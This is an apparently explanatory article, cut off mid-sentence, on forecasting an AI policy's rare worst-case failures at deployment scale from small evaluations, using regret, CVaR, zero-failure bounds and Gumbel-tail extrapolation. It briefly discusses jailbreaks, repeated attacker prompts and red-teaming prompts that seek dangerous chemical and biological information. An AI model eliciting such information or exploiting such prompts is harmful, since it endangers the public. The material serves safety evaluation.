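# Predicting a policy's tail regret at deployment scale from small evaluations

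## What is tail regret, and why do evaluations miss it?

Tail regret is the loss a trained system incurs on the rarest and worst tasks it receives. It is hard to measure because developers can test a system on only a small share of the tasks users will later give it. Typical evaluation sets for language models contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A failure that occurs on one message in a million would probably not appear in a test of a few thousand prompts, but it would occur about 2,500 times a day at that volume. Below, M is the number of tasks a developer can score before release, and N is the much larger number the system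 receives afterwards.

### Return, regret and risk scores

A policy is a trained system that maps what it observes to actions or text. An agent that steers through a maze is a policy, and so is a language model that answers prompts. A task is a single input to a policy, such as one maze layout or one prompt.

In reinforcement learning, an agent's return on a task is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards discounted. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.9, an agent that arrives after five steps gets a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and one that arrives after ten steps gets about 0.35.

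Regret is the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return on the same task. Suppose the shortest path takes five steps and earns 0.59. The policy follows it in nine runs out of ten and walks into a trap in the other, earning nothing. Its average return is 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53, so its regret is 0.06. If a wall cuts off the goal, every policy earns zero, so regret is also zero. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) use this property to generate hard training mazes in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Searching for low returns tends to produce impossible mazes, so they search for high regret, which produces mazes that some agent can solve. They trace the aim of minimizing worst-case regret to the statistician Leonard Savage. Since the best possible return is usually unknown, they train a second agent on the same mazes and estimate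 regret from the gap between the two agents' returns.

Regret is one example of a risk score, a continuous number for each task that rises as the policy comes closer to failure. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) score each layout of a small gridworld by the agent's expected regret. For language models, the usual starting point is the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response to one fixed prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. The two scores are equal when an acceptable answer gets a reward of 1, an unwanted one gets 0, and the best policy always answers acceptably. A model with elicitation probability p then gets an average reward of 1 − p, so its regret is p.

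### The score that one task in N exceeds

A policy might have regrets of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70 on ten layouts. The average is 0.13, which gives little indication that one regret is as high as 0.70. The survival function gives the fraction of tasks above a chosen score, which here is 0.3 for a score of 0.08 and 0.1 for a score of 0.5. A quantile instead gives the score that corresponds to a chosen fraction. Two layouts in ten exceed 0.10, so 0.10 is the 80% quantile, also known in finance as the value at risk.

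Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases. For the worst fifth of these layouts, it is the mean of 0.30 and 0.70, or 0.50. If the worst regret rose from 0.70 to 0.90, the 80% quantile would stay at 0.10 while the CVaR would rise to 0.60. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) criticizes quantiles for not measuring the losses beyond them. That paper labels the worst 5% of losses with α = 0.95, while *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses α = 0.05.

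For a deployment of N tasks the natural fraction is one in N. Write f(x) for the risk score of a random deployment task x. The target Q(N) is then the score that satisfies

P[f(x) ≥ Q(N)] = 1/N.

If one layout in 10,000 has a regret of 0.8 or more, Q(10,000) is 0.8. The CVaR is the mean regret over the worst 1/N of tasks, so it is never smaller than Q(N).

A deployer would rather know the worst score among the N tasks, but that score is random and would differ between two deployments of the same policy. Jones and colleagues, like Schwarzer and Niekum, therefore forecast Q(N), which is a fixed property of the policy and its task distribution. Q(N) is a reasonable stand-in for the worst score because on average one task in the deployment reaches it, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, about 63% for large N. The worst score falls between Q(N/3) and Q(10N) in roughly 85%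 of deployments. How wide that range is in units of regret depends on how steeply the scores rise in the tail.

### Three quantities for a deployment

For a language model that answers N prompts, Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk, all computed from the prompts' elicitation probabilities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the N prompts. Behaviour frequency is the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, which is the survival function at that threshold. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once:

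1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

A policy might answer 10,000 prompts, of which 7,000 never produce the unwanted behaviour, 2,990 produce it with probability 0.001, and ten produce it with probability 0.01. The highest elicitation probability is only 0.01. Yet the chance that all 10,000 answers are free of failures is 0.999²⁹⁹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.045, so the chance of at least one failure is about 95%. The table compares this case with one in which a single prompt carries all the risk.

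| Quantity, over 10,000 prompts | 2,990 prompts at 0.001, ten at 0.01 | One prompt at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Fraction of prompts above 0.5 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Fraction of prompts above 0.005 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Probability of at least one failure | 95% | 95% |
| Expected number of failures | 3.09 | 0.95 |

The aggregate risk is the same in both columns, but the remedies differ. Blocking the one bad prompt in the right-hand column removes the risk entirely. Blocking the ten riskiest prompts in the left-hand column still leaves a 95% probability of a failure, because nearly all of the risk comes from the thousands of other prompts. Jones and colleagues expect much of the risk in a deployment to come from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, but in their experiments they also found high aggregate risk where no single prompt had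 a high elicitation probability.

The relevant quantity depends on who sends the prompts. Aggregate risk describes ordinary traffic, where each prompt gets one answer. An attacker who can resend the most effective prompt cares about the highest elicitation probability. Even if that probability is only 0.01, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It approximates the probability of at least one harmful output that day by the expected number, which is 1. The actual probability is about 63%. The approximation works only when the expected number is well below one.

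### Rare tasks and rare outputs

Some policies fail every time on a kind of task that few users ever bring. Others fail on ordinary tasks, but only rarely, because language models usually choose their words at random, and the same prompt can get 9,999 acceptable replies and one harmful one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, isolate rare tasks by making the model always pick its most likely next token, so that all the randomness lies in the prompt. Angell and colleagues isolate rare outputs by holding the prompt fixed, and they report prompts on which harmful replies appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

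You can't tell from the overall failure rate which of these is causing the failures. Suppose policy A always fails on one task in 10,000, and policy B fails one time in 10,000 on every task. Over a billion tasks, each produces about 100,000 failures. A tester who runs one ordinary prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing policy B fail, but would never see policy A fail. Most benchmarks are especially weak at catching rare outputs. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), they typically run each prompt one to three times, and a prompt that elicits a failure 1% of the time will produce none in three runs 97% of the time.

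Regret uses the policy's average return on a task, so it dilutes a rare bad run. If a policy takes an action that loses 100 units of return once in every 10,000 runs of an ordinary layout, that action adds only 0.01 to the layout's regret. A high quantile of regret across tasks therefore mostly reflects bad layouts rather than bad luck on good ones. *Return Capping* (2025) instead defines CVaR over individual runs, as the average of the lowest share of returns, which puts the run that loses 100 units at the very bottom of the distribution.

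### More tasks, or different tasks

Schwarzer and Niekum give an example in which an evaluation misses a failure only because it has far fewer prompts than the deployment. Suppose a chat model refuses almost all harmful requests, but one prompt in 100 million will probably get it to help. An evaluation of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt. A deployment of ten billion prompts, about four days of ChatGPT traffic at the mid-2025 rate, contains about a hundred. The evaluation prompts come from exactly the same source as the deployment prompts, and a second evaluation of a million fresh prompts would almost certainly find no failures either.

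The same thing happens in experiments small enough to run on one computer. In Schwarzer and Niekum's gridworld, about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps, and the rest contain none. By the arithmetic above, an evaluation set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including no trap layouts, while a deployment set of 1,920 has a 94% chance of including at least one.

Larger evaluations can detect rarer failures, but they still have this limit. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method used at OpenAI, in which real conversations with an earlier model are cut off after a user's message and the new model writes the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003% of traffic. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just under that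 threshold could still occur about 75,000 times daily. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million (the chance is a little under 10%).

A change in the tasks is a separate problem. If someone publishes a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals), the one-in-100-million prompt type might become one in 10,000, and the same ten billion prompts would then contain a million of them. Testing more prompts from the old source would not reveal this. Williams and colleagues raise a similar worry about new abilities, such as using a tool that the earlier model lacked, because old conversations may never require them. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from one distribution, so their forecast only has to account for the difference in the number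 of prompts.

CVaR gives a limited guarantee against such changes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that the CVaR of the worst fraction α equals the highest average loss under any reweighting that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely. In the ten-layout example, if no layout becomes more than five times as common, the worst shift puts all the weight on the two bad ones and gives an average regret of 0.50. The jailbreak just described makes its prompt type 10,000 times as common. Only a CVaR over the worst 0.01% of prompts or less would cover it, and estimating that already requires knowledge of the tail.

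### Why a continuous score helps

Pass/fail results on M tasks give almost no information about failures much rarer than one in M. Wu and Hilton note that the observed failure rate is then almost always exactly zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. A risk score, by contrast, gives a number for every task, including those the policy passes.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts once, without a failure. The first model's highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁹. The second has ten prompts with probabilities between 0.001 and 0.02 and is near zero on the rest, so it would still have at least an 82% chance of answering all 1,000 without a failure. Their pass/fail results are identical, but their highest probabilities differ by seven orders of magnitude. In the second model, about one prompt in a hundred reaches 0.001, and one in a thousand reaches 0.02. If every tenfold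 increase in prompts kept multiplying the highest probability by twenty, a deployment of 10,000 prompts would be likely to include one near 0.4. Jones and colleagues extrapolate in a similar way, using a straight line on a transformed scale.

Probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹ are measurable because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular text gives the probability of that exact text in a single pass, without sampling. However, this score leaves out harmful instructions that are worded slightly differently. Repeated sampling can count those too, but 100 replies to a prompt will usually contain no failures if its elicitation probability is well below 0.01, and the estimate will then be zero.

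Even exact scores describe only the kinds of task in the evaluation set. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster can predict the rare scores from the common inputs alone. For example, a million low scores on ordinary prompts may provide no information about the score on a prompt that occurs once in 100 million.

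## How much can a clean evaluation prove without assumptions?

If a policy passes all M tasks in an evaluation, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 3/M of tasks. This limit holds for any shape of tail, provided the evaluation tasks are independent and come from the same source as the deployment tasks. After 1,000 clean tasks the limit is 0.3%, which still allows three million failures in a deployment of a billion tasks. No method can prove a much lower limit from the same results without assuming something about tasks that the evaluation did not contain.

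### Zero failures in M trials

Suppose a policy fails on a random task with probability p. It passes M independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^M. The upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^M = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives M log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/M. Any policy with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such evaluations.

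With M clean trials, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the upper limit on p by only about half, from 3/M to 4.6/M. Getting a much lower limit takes many more trials. For the expected number of failures in a billion tasks to be at most one, p must be at most 10⁻⁹. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion clean trials, three times the size of the deployment.

When an evaluation contains failures, the usual method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which applies the same reasoning to both ends of the range. Suppose a policy fails on ten of 10,000 tasks. The upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which ten or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, about 0.184%. The lower end is the rate at which ten or more would have a 2.5% chance, about 0.048%. Over a billion tasks, these rates correspond to between 480,000 and 1.84 million failures. A more precise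 estimate requires observing many more failures. According to Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, estimating a failure rate p to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence takes roughly 480/p samples, or 480 million for a one-in-a-million failure.

When tasks are dependent, the effective M is smaller than the number of tasks. If an evaluation of 1,000 prompts consists of 100 requests in ten wordings each, and the wordings of a request always pass or fail together, it contains only 100 independent trials and the limit rises to 3%. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues warn robot researchers about other violations of the limit's assumptions in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), such as repeating trials until enough of them succeed, or letting the light change at sunset during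 a test.

### What the highest evaluation score bounds

A continuous risk score runs into the same limit. Suppose the scores of the M evaluation tasks and the N deployment tasks are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each of the M + N tasks is then equally likely to have the highest score, and the probability that it belongs to the deployment is

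N/(M + N).

Suppose the scores on M evaluation tasks and N deployment tasks are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The highest score overall then comes from a deployment task with probability N/(M + N), which is 99.9% for M = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000. Any one deployment task scores above all M evaluation tasks with probability 1/(M + 1), so on average about 999 of the million deployment tasks score higher than anything in the evaluation. These results hold for every continuous distribution, so they give no information about how much higher those scores are.

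The highest evaluation score can still bound a less extreme quantile from above. It fails to bound the 99.9% quantile only if all M scores fall below that quantile, which happens with probability 0.999^M. Keeping this probability under 5% takes 2,995 tasks. Using the second-highest score gives a tighter bound but takes about 4,740 tasks. More generally, using the highest score to bound Q(N), the score that one task in N exceeds, takes about 3N evaluation tasks. A deployment of a million tasks would therefore require an evaluation of about three million. With 1,000 evaluation tasks, the highest score bounds only the level that one task in 334 exceeds.

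To bound CVaR, a developer also needs a maximum possible score, because one unseen kind of task with an enormous score could raise the average without limit. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the highest of 1,000 evaluation scores is 0.2. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of tasks score above 0.2. In the worst case, all of these score 1 and the other 0.7% of tasks in the worst 1% score 0.2, so the CVaR over the worst 1% is at most 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Over the worst 0.1%, the same calculation gives a bound of 1, which is no tighter than the assumed maximum.

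Some methods bound the whole survival function at once. Under the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, with 95% confidence, the true fraction of tasks above any score is at most √(log 20 / 2M) higher than the observed fraction, at all scores simultaneously. In machine learning, quantile risk control uses such bounds to limit several quantiles and the CVaR together, with one 5% chance of error for all of them. The DKW bound is loose in the tail. With 1,000 tasks, its margin is 3.9 percentage points, so up to 3.9% of tasks could score above the highest observed score, whereas the 3/M rule gives a limit of 0.3%. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million tasks.

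Robotics researchers often have fewer than 50 trials, and Vincent and colleagues try to learn as much as possible from them. For continuous rewards, they use a tighter version of the DKW bound. For pass/fail results, they turn to a rarely used variant of Clopper–Pearson that adds a random number U between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. If a robot succeeds in all 20 of 20 trials, Clopper–Pearson gives a lower limit of 86.1% on its success rate. The randomized limit is (0.05/(1 − U))^(1/20), which is 89.1% for U = 0.5.

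This bound is as tight as possible on average while keeping exactly 95% confidence. But whenever U exceeds 0.95, the limit after 20 successes is 100%. About one clean evaluation in twenty would therefore imply that the robot is perfect, which makes the method a poor choice for ruling out rare catastrophes.

Sometimes a developer can't run the new policy and has only records of decisions made under an older one, such as past treatments of patients. In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023) use such records to compute an upper limit on the next case's loss that holds with a chosen probability. They weight each record by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the recorded action. Since the old policy's probabilities are usually estimates, they allow the estimated odds to be off by up to a factor of Γ. If the estimated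 probability is 50% and Γ is 2, the true probability could be between one third and two thirds. For a new policy that always takes the action, the weight is then between 1.5 and 3.

In simulations with a known past policy, the limits held at every confidence level, while a standard weighted estimate of the quantile was too low in the tail. But the guarantee covers only one future case. Even without reweighting, the highest of M recorded losses bounds the next loss with probability only M/(M + 1), and bounding the next million losses at once is far harder.

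### Two policies with identical results

Suppose policies A and B behave identically except on one rare kind of task, which makes up one task in a million. A's regret is at most 0.1 on every task, while B's regret on the rare kind is 1, the maximum. In a deployment of ten million tasks, about ten are of the rare kind, so Q(10,000,000) is 1 for B and at most 0.1 for A. An evaluation of 1,000 tasks has a 99.9% chance of including no tasks of the rare kind. A and B then get identical scores, so any estimator must return the same number for both.

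This makes an informative bound impossible without further assumptions. A bound that holds with 95% confidence for every possible policy must be at least 1, the maximum regret, in at least 95% of evaluations of B. Since the results for A and B differ in at most 0.1% of evaluations, the bound must also be at least 1 in at least 94.9% of evaluations of A, even though A is safe.

A developer can avoid this result by assuming that policies like B do not occur, or by collecting different evidence, for example by deliberately testing more of the rare tasks. The argument does not establish how often trained policies resemble B. If most policies get worse gradually from ordinary tasks to rare ones, assuming that policies like B do not occur may work well in practice, but a clean evaluation can't confirm that assumption.

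### Life-critical software

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system required to fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait would still be 114 years.

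They also checked whether the trend during debugging could shorten the test. In one program, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line on a logarithmic scale predicted that the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. Even if the trend held perfectly, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because frequent bugs tend to appear first, leaving increasingly rare ones. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

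Redundancy supports a very low estimate of the failure rate only if the programs fail independently. If three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails independently with probability 10⁻⁶ per run, the probability that two or more fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence the hourly probability could be as high as about 10⁻². They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

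Clean tests can easily miss such a correlation. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low. A developer who multiplies a language model's failure rate by the miss rate of its output filter also assumes independence.

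One response is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which no one could assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Later writers often credited the two researchers with a fixed limit like this. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply that they never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts mattered more, such as whether the procedure that checks the outputs is reliable. If a grader catches only half of all failures, for example, the 3/M bound doubles to 6/M.

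### How much the prior decides

The 95% in the 3/M rule is how often a test would catch a bad policy, not the probability that this particular policy is good. A Bayesian analysis gives that probability, but it requires a prior, a distribution that describes what the developer believed about p before the test.

The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a failure probability. If the prior is Beta(a, b), then after M clean trials the updated distribution is Beta(a, b + M), with mean a/(a + b + M). Beta(1, 1) makes all failure probabilities equally likely, and Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, is another common choice for someone with little prior information. Beta(1, 999999) describes a developer who expects about one failure in a million. The table shows what each prior implies after 1,000 clean trials.

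| Prior | Mean of p before | Mean of p after | 95% upper limit after | Expected failures in a billion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 998,000 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 500,000 |
| Beta(1, 999,999) | 0.000001 | 0.000000999 | 0.0000030 | 999 |

The forecasts from the two vague priors differ by a factor of two, and the flat one reproduces the 3/M limit. The confident prior, Beta(1, 999,999), gives a forecast about a thousand times lower, but the test contributed almost nothing to it. A developer who started with the flat prior would reach this prior after 999,998 clean trials, so another thousand lower the mean by only 0.1%.

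Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian methods and reach the same conclusion. For an observer with a flat prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t hours. To conclude after 1,000 hours without failure that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million more, the observer in one of their examples must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test.

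### Miles of driving

The best-known use of these calculations is *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which calculates how many miles of test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are reliable. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule above, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a rate takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

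At the time, Paddock told the trade site GlobalSpec that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles. Without a fatality, that distance would bound the fatality rate at roughly 210 times the human one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. If none of those miles included a fatality, they would lower the bound to about 14 times the human rate. More common events need much less driving. For a type of crash 100 times as frequent as fatal ones, 2.75 million miles without such a crash would be enough to bound its rate at the human one.

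Zhao and colleagues show how the fatality figure changes with prior confidence. They object to priors like the Beta distribution because choosing a complete curve adds beliefs that the assessor can't justify. They ask only for a probability θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, then use the least favourable prior consistent with it. For a clean test, this prior puts the remaining probability just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. Each clean mile is then slight evidence that the car meets the goal, and after n miles the odds that it does have grown by a factor of e^(n(p − ε)).

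In the example, p is the human fatality rate and ε is a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Solving e^(n(p − ε)) = 19/9 for n gives 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. A clean record that satisfies the first assessor could therefore be far too short for the second. No amount of clean driving supports a bound lower than ε.

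An updated car needs many more test miles. If the old version has 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80% confident of that, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. Fatalities raise the requirement further. After 43 deaths, the assessor who began with 90% confidence would need 79 billion miles to support a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers, compared with about 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's method.

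These calculations still treat each mile as an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative approach to assessors who doubt that the trials are independent. In its driving example, confidence in the bound can eventually get close to 100% even after some failures, although consecutive failures require more testing than scattered ones.

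Assumptions about the shape of the tail can reduce the testing needed far more than a prior of this kind can. If scores follow an exponential distribution, a formula from Ahn and colleagues implies that about 150,000 samples are enough to estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 10%, compared with 480 million by counting. If the tail has a different shape, the estimate can be badly wrong no matter how many samples are used.

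## How are the highest evaluation scores extrapolated, and how accurate is it?

A developer who assumes a shape for the tail can fit it to the highest evaluation scores and extend it to rarer tasks. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples, narrows the choice to three families of shapes. Jones and colleagues use one of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a deployment. On prompts that sought dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the highest probability in a simulated deployment. The other forecasts missed by several orders of magnitude on average.

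### Three families of maxima

Suppose risk scores follow an exponential distribution, so that a fraction e^(−x) of tasks score above x. The probability that none of N tasks scores above log N + x is

(1 − e^(−x)/N)^N,

which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as N grows. This limit is the Gumbel distribution. Since it doesn't depend on N, the highest score usually stays within a few units of log N, and multiplying N by ten raises it by about log 10, or 2.3.

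For other distributions, the location and spread of the highest score change differently with N, so statisticians rescale it by subtracting a location and dividing by a scale. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the rescaled highest score converges to any limit other than a constant, that limit belongs to one of three families. Exponential, normal and lognormal scores lead to the Gumbel family. Scores with a tail so heavy that the survival function falls only as a power of the score lead to the Fréchet family, and multiplying N by ten then multiplies the highest score by a roughly constant factor. Scores with a ceiling, such as uniformly distributed ones, usually lead to the Weibull family, and the highest score approaches the ceiling as N grows.

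### Scores above a threshold

A maximum is a single number from the whole evaluation. Fitting a curve to every score above a high threshold u uses more of the data. For the same distributions, the amount y by which these scores exceed u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, with survival function

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is the scale of the tail and ξ is its shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends σ/|ξ| above the threshold. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail.

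If one task in 100 scores above u, the score that one task in N exceeds is

Q(N) = u + σ[(N/100)^ξ − 1]/ξ,

or u + σ log(N/100) when ξ = 0. The table shows how far above the threshold this score lies when σ = 1.

| Tail | One task in 1,000 | One task in 10,000 | One task in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (ξ = −0.5) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Exponential (ξ = 0) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Heavy (ξ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |

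An evaluation of 1,000 tasks reaches only the first column, where the heavy tail is about three times as high as the bounded one, but at one task in 100,000 the heavy tail is over thirty times as high. The developer therefore needs a good estimate of ξ, but only about ten of the 1,000 scores lie above the threshold. For large samples, the standard error of the usual estimate is (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the threshold. With n = 10 and a true ξ of 0, that is about 0.32, so an estimate of −0.5 or 0.5 would not be very surprising.

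*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that estimates of ξ from small samples can be misleading. In the experiment, a classifier scored the toxicity of completions from four open-weight language models between 0 and 1. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold for each, or roughly 31,000 prompts if the threshold is the 95% quantile.

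The estimates of ξ also depended on the scale of the score. On the raw toxicity scores, they were between 0.9 and 1.2 at the 95% quantile. Those values imply very heavy tails, which scores with a ceiling of 1 cannot have. Zhou then converted each score s to its log odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which have no ceiling. For the top 1% of scores, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0, close to an exponential tail. Each model's estimate still varied considerably with the choice of threshold, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.19.

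### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues avoid estimating ξ from a handful of scores. They transform the elicitation probabilities to remove the ceiling at 1, then assume that the tail is exponential on the new scale. Their Gumbel-tail method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the M evaluation prompts.
2. Convert each p to an elicitation score, −log(−log p). This score is about −3.0 for p = 10⁻⁹, −1.9 for p = 0.001, 0 for p = 0.37 and 4.6 for p = 0.99.
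3. Rank the scores, and estimate the survival at the i-th highest as i/(M + 1), which is the average fraction of tasks that score above the i-th highest of M.
4. Fit a straight line, log(survival) = a × score + b, to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative.
5. Set the survival to 1/N and solve for the score:

Q(N) = −(log N + b)/a.

The forecast elicitation probability is then exp(−e^(−Q(N))).

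Jones and colleagues do not state the formula in the third step, but Schwarzer and Niekum found that it matches the points and the line in one of their plots.

The line is equivalent to a power law. If one prompt in N has an elicitation probability above p(N), then −log p(N) equals a constant times N^(1/a), which falls as N grows because a is negative.

Jones and colleagues give two reasons to expect this pattern. The first, which they present only as a possible relationship, is an analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, in which the log of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the log of training compute. A model's loss on a text is the negative log of the probability it assigns to that text, so −log p corresponds to the loss. Drawing more prompts and keeping the most effective one is a weak form of optimization, so N corresponds to compute.

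Their second, more general reason is that the maxima of many distributions approach a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is almost exponential. The Gumbel survival function is 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β) for a location μ and a scale β. When ε is small, the survival function is close to ε, so its logarithm is close to −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x. This argument doesn't establish how far a line through ten scores will stay accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that normal and lognormal scores also have Gumbel maxima, although their log survival curves bend.

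### A worked example

Suppose an evaluation of 999 prompts has a highest elicitation score of −1 (p = 0.066) and a tenth-highest score of −2 (p = 0.0006), and the eight scores between them lie on one line. The estimated survival is 0.001 at the highest score and 0.01 at the tenth. The slope and intercept are

a = (log 0.001 − log 0.01)/(−1 + 2) = −2.30,

b = log 0.001 − (−2.30)(−1) = −9.21.

For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, log N is 11.51. The forecast score is −(11.51 − 9.21)/(−2.30) = 1, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.69. Every tenfold increase in N adds 1 to the score, so the forecast probability rises from 0.066 at one prompt in 1,000 to 0.37 at one in 10,000 and 0.69 at one in 100,000.

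The sign of b is easy to get wrong. The final formula in Jones and colleagues' derivation has log N − b, which does not follow from the line above it, while Schwarzer and Niekum give log N + b. Setting N = 1,000 checks the sign, because the result should be the highest evaluation score. Here the formula with log N + b gives the correct value of −1, while the one with log N − b gives 7.

In this example, the evaluation would probably contain no failures if the model answered each prompt once and the other 989 prompts had negligible elicitation probabilities. But if the line still holds above the highest evaluation score, about 100 of the 100,000 deployment prompts would exceed that score. Their elicitation probabilities would average about 0.18, so they alone would produce about 18 failures.

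The same line gives the behaviour frequency, the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.37, and the line predicts that about one in 23,000 prompts will score higher. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about four such prompts on average, and would have about a 99% chance of containing at least one. Jones and colleagues suggest using forecasts like this during a deployment to estimate how much longer it can continue at low risk.

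Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one answer, is forecast by simulating a deployment. Each simulated prompt gets the elicitation probability at a random quantile. This probability is the observed value if the quantile is within the evaluation's range, and comes from the extrapolated line if the quantile is rarer.

### Forecasts for harmful requests

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether models would provide information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts intended to draw out the information. They discarded prompts that already contained the answer's key term and randomly split the rest into evaluation and deployment sets, so both sets came from the same distribution.

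Measuring the probability of any harmful answer would have taken a great deal of sampling, so most of the experiments used one of two substitutes:

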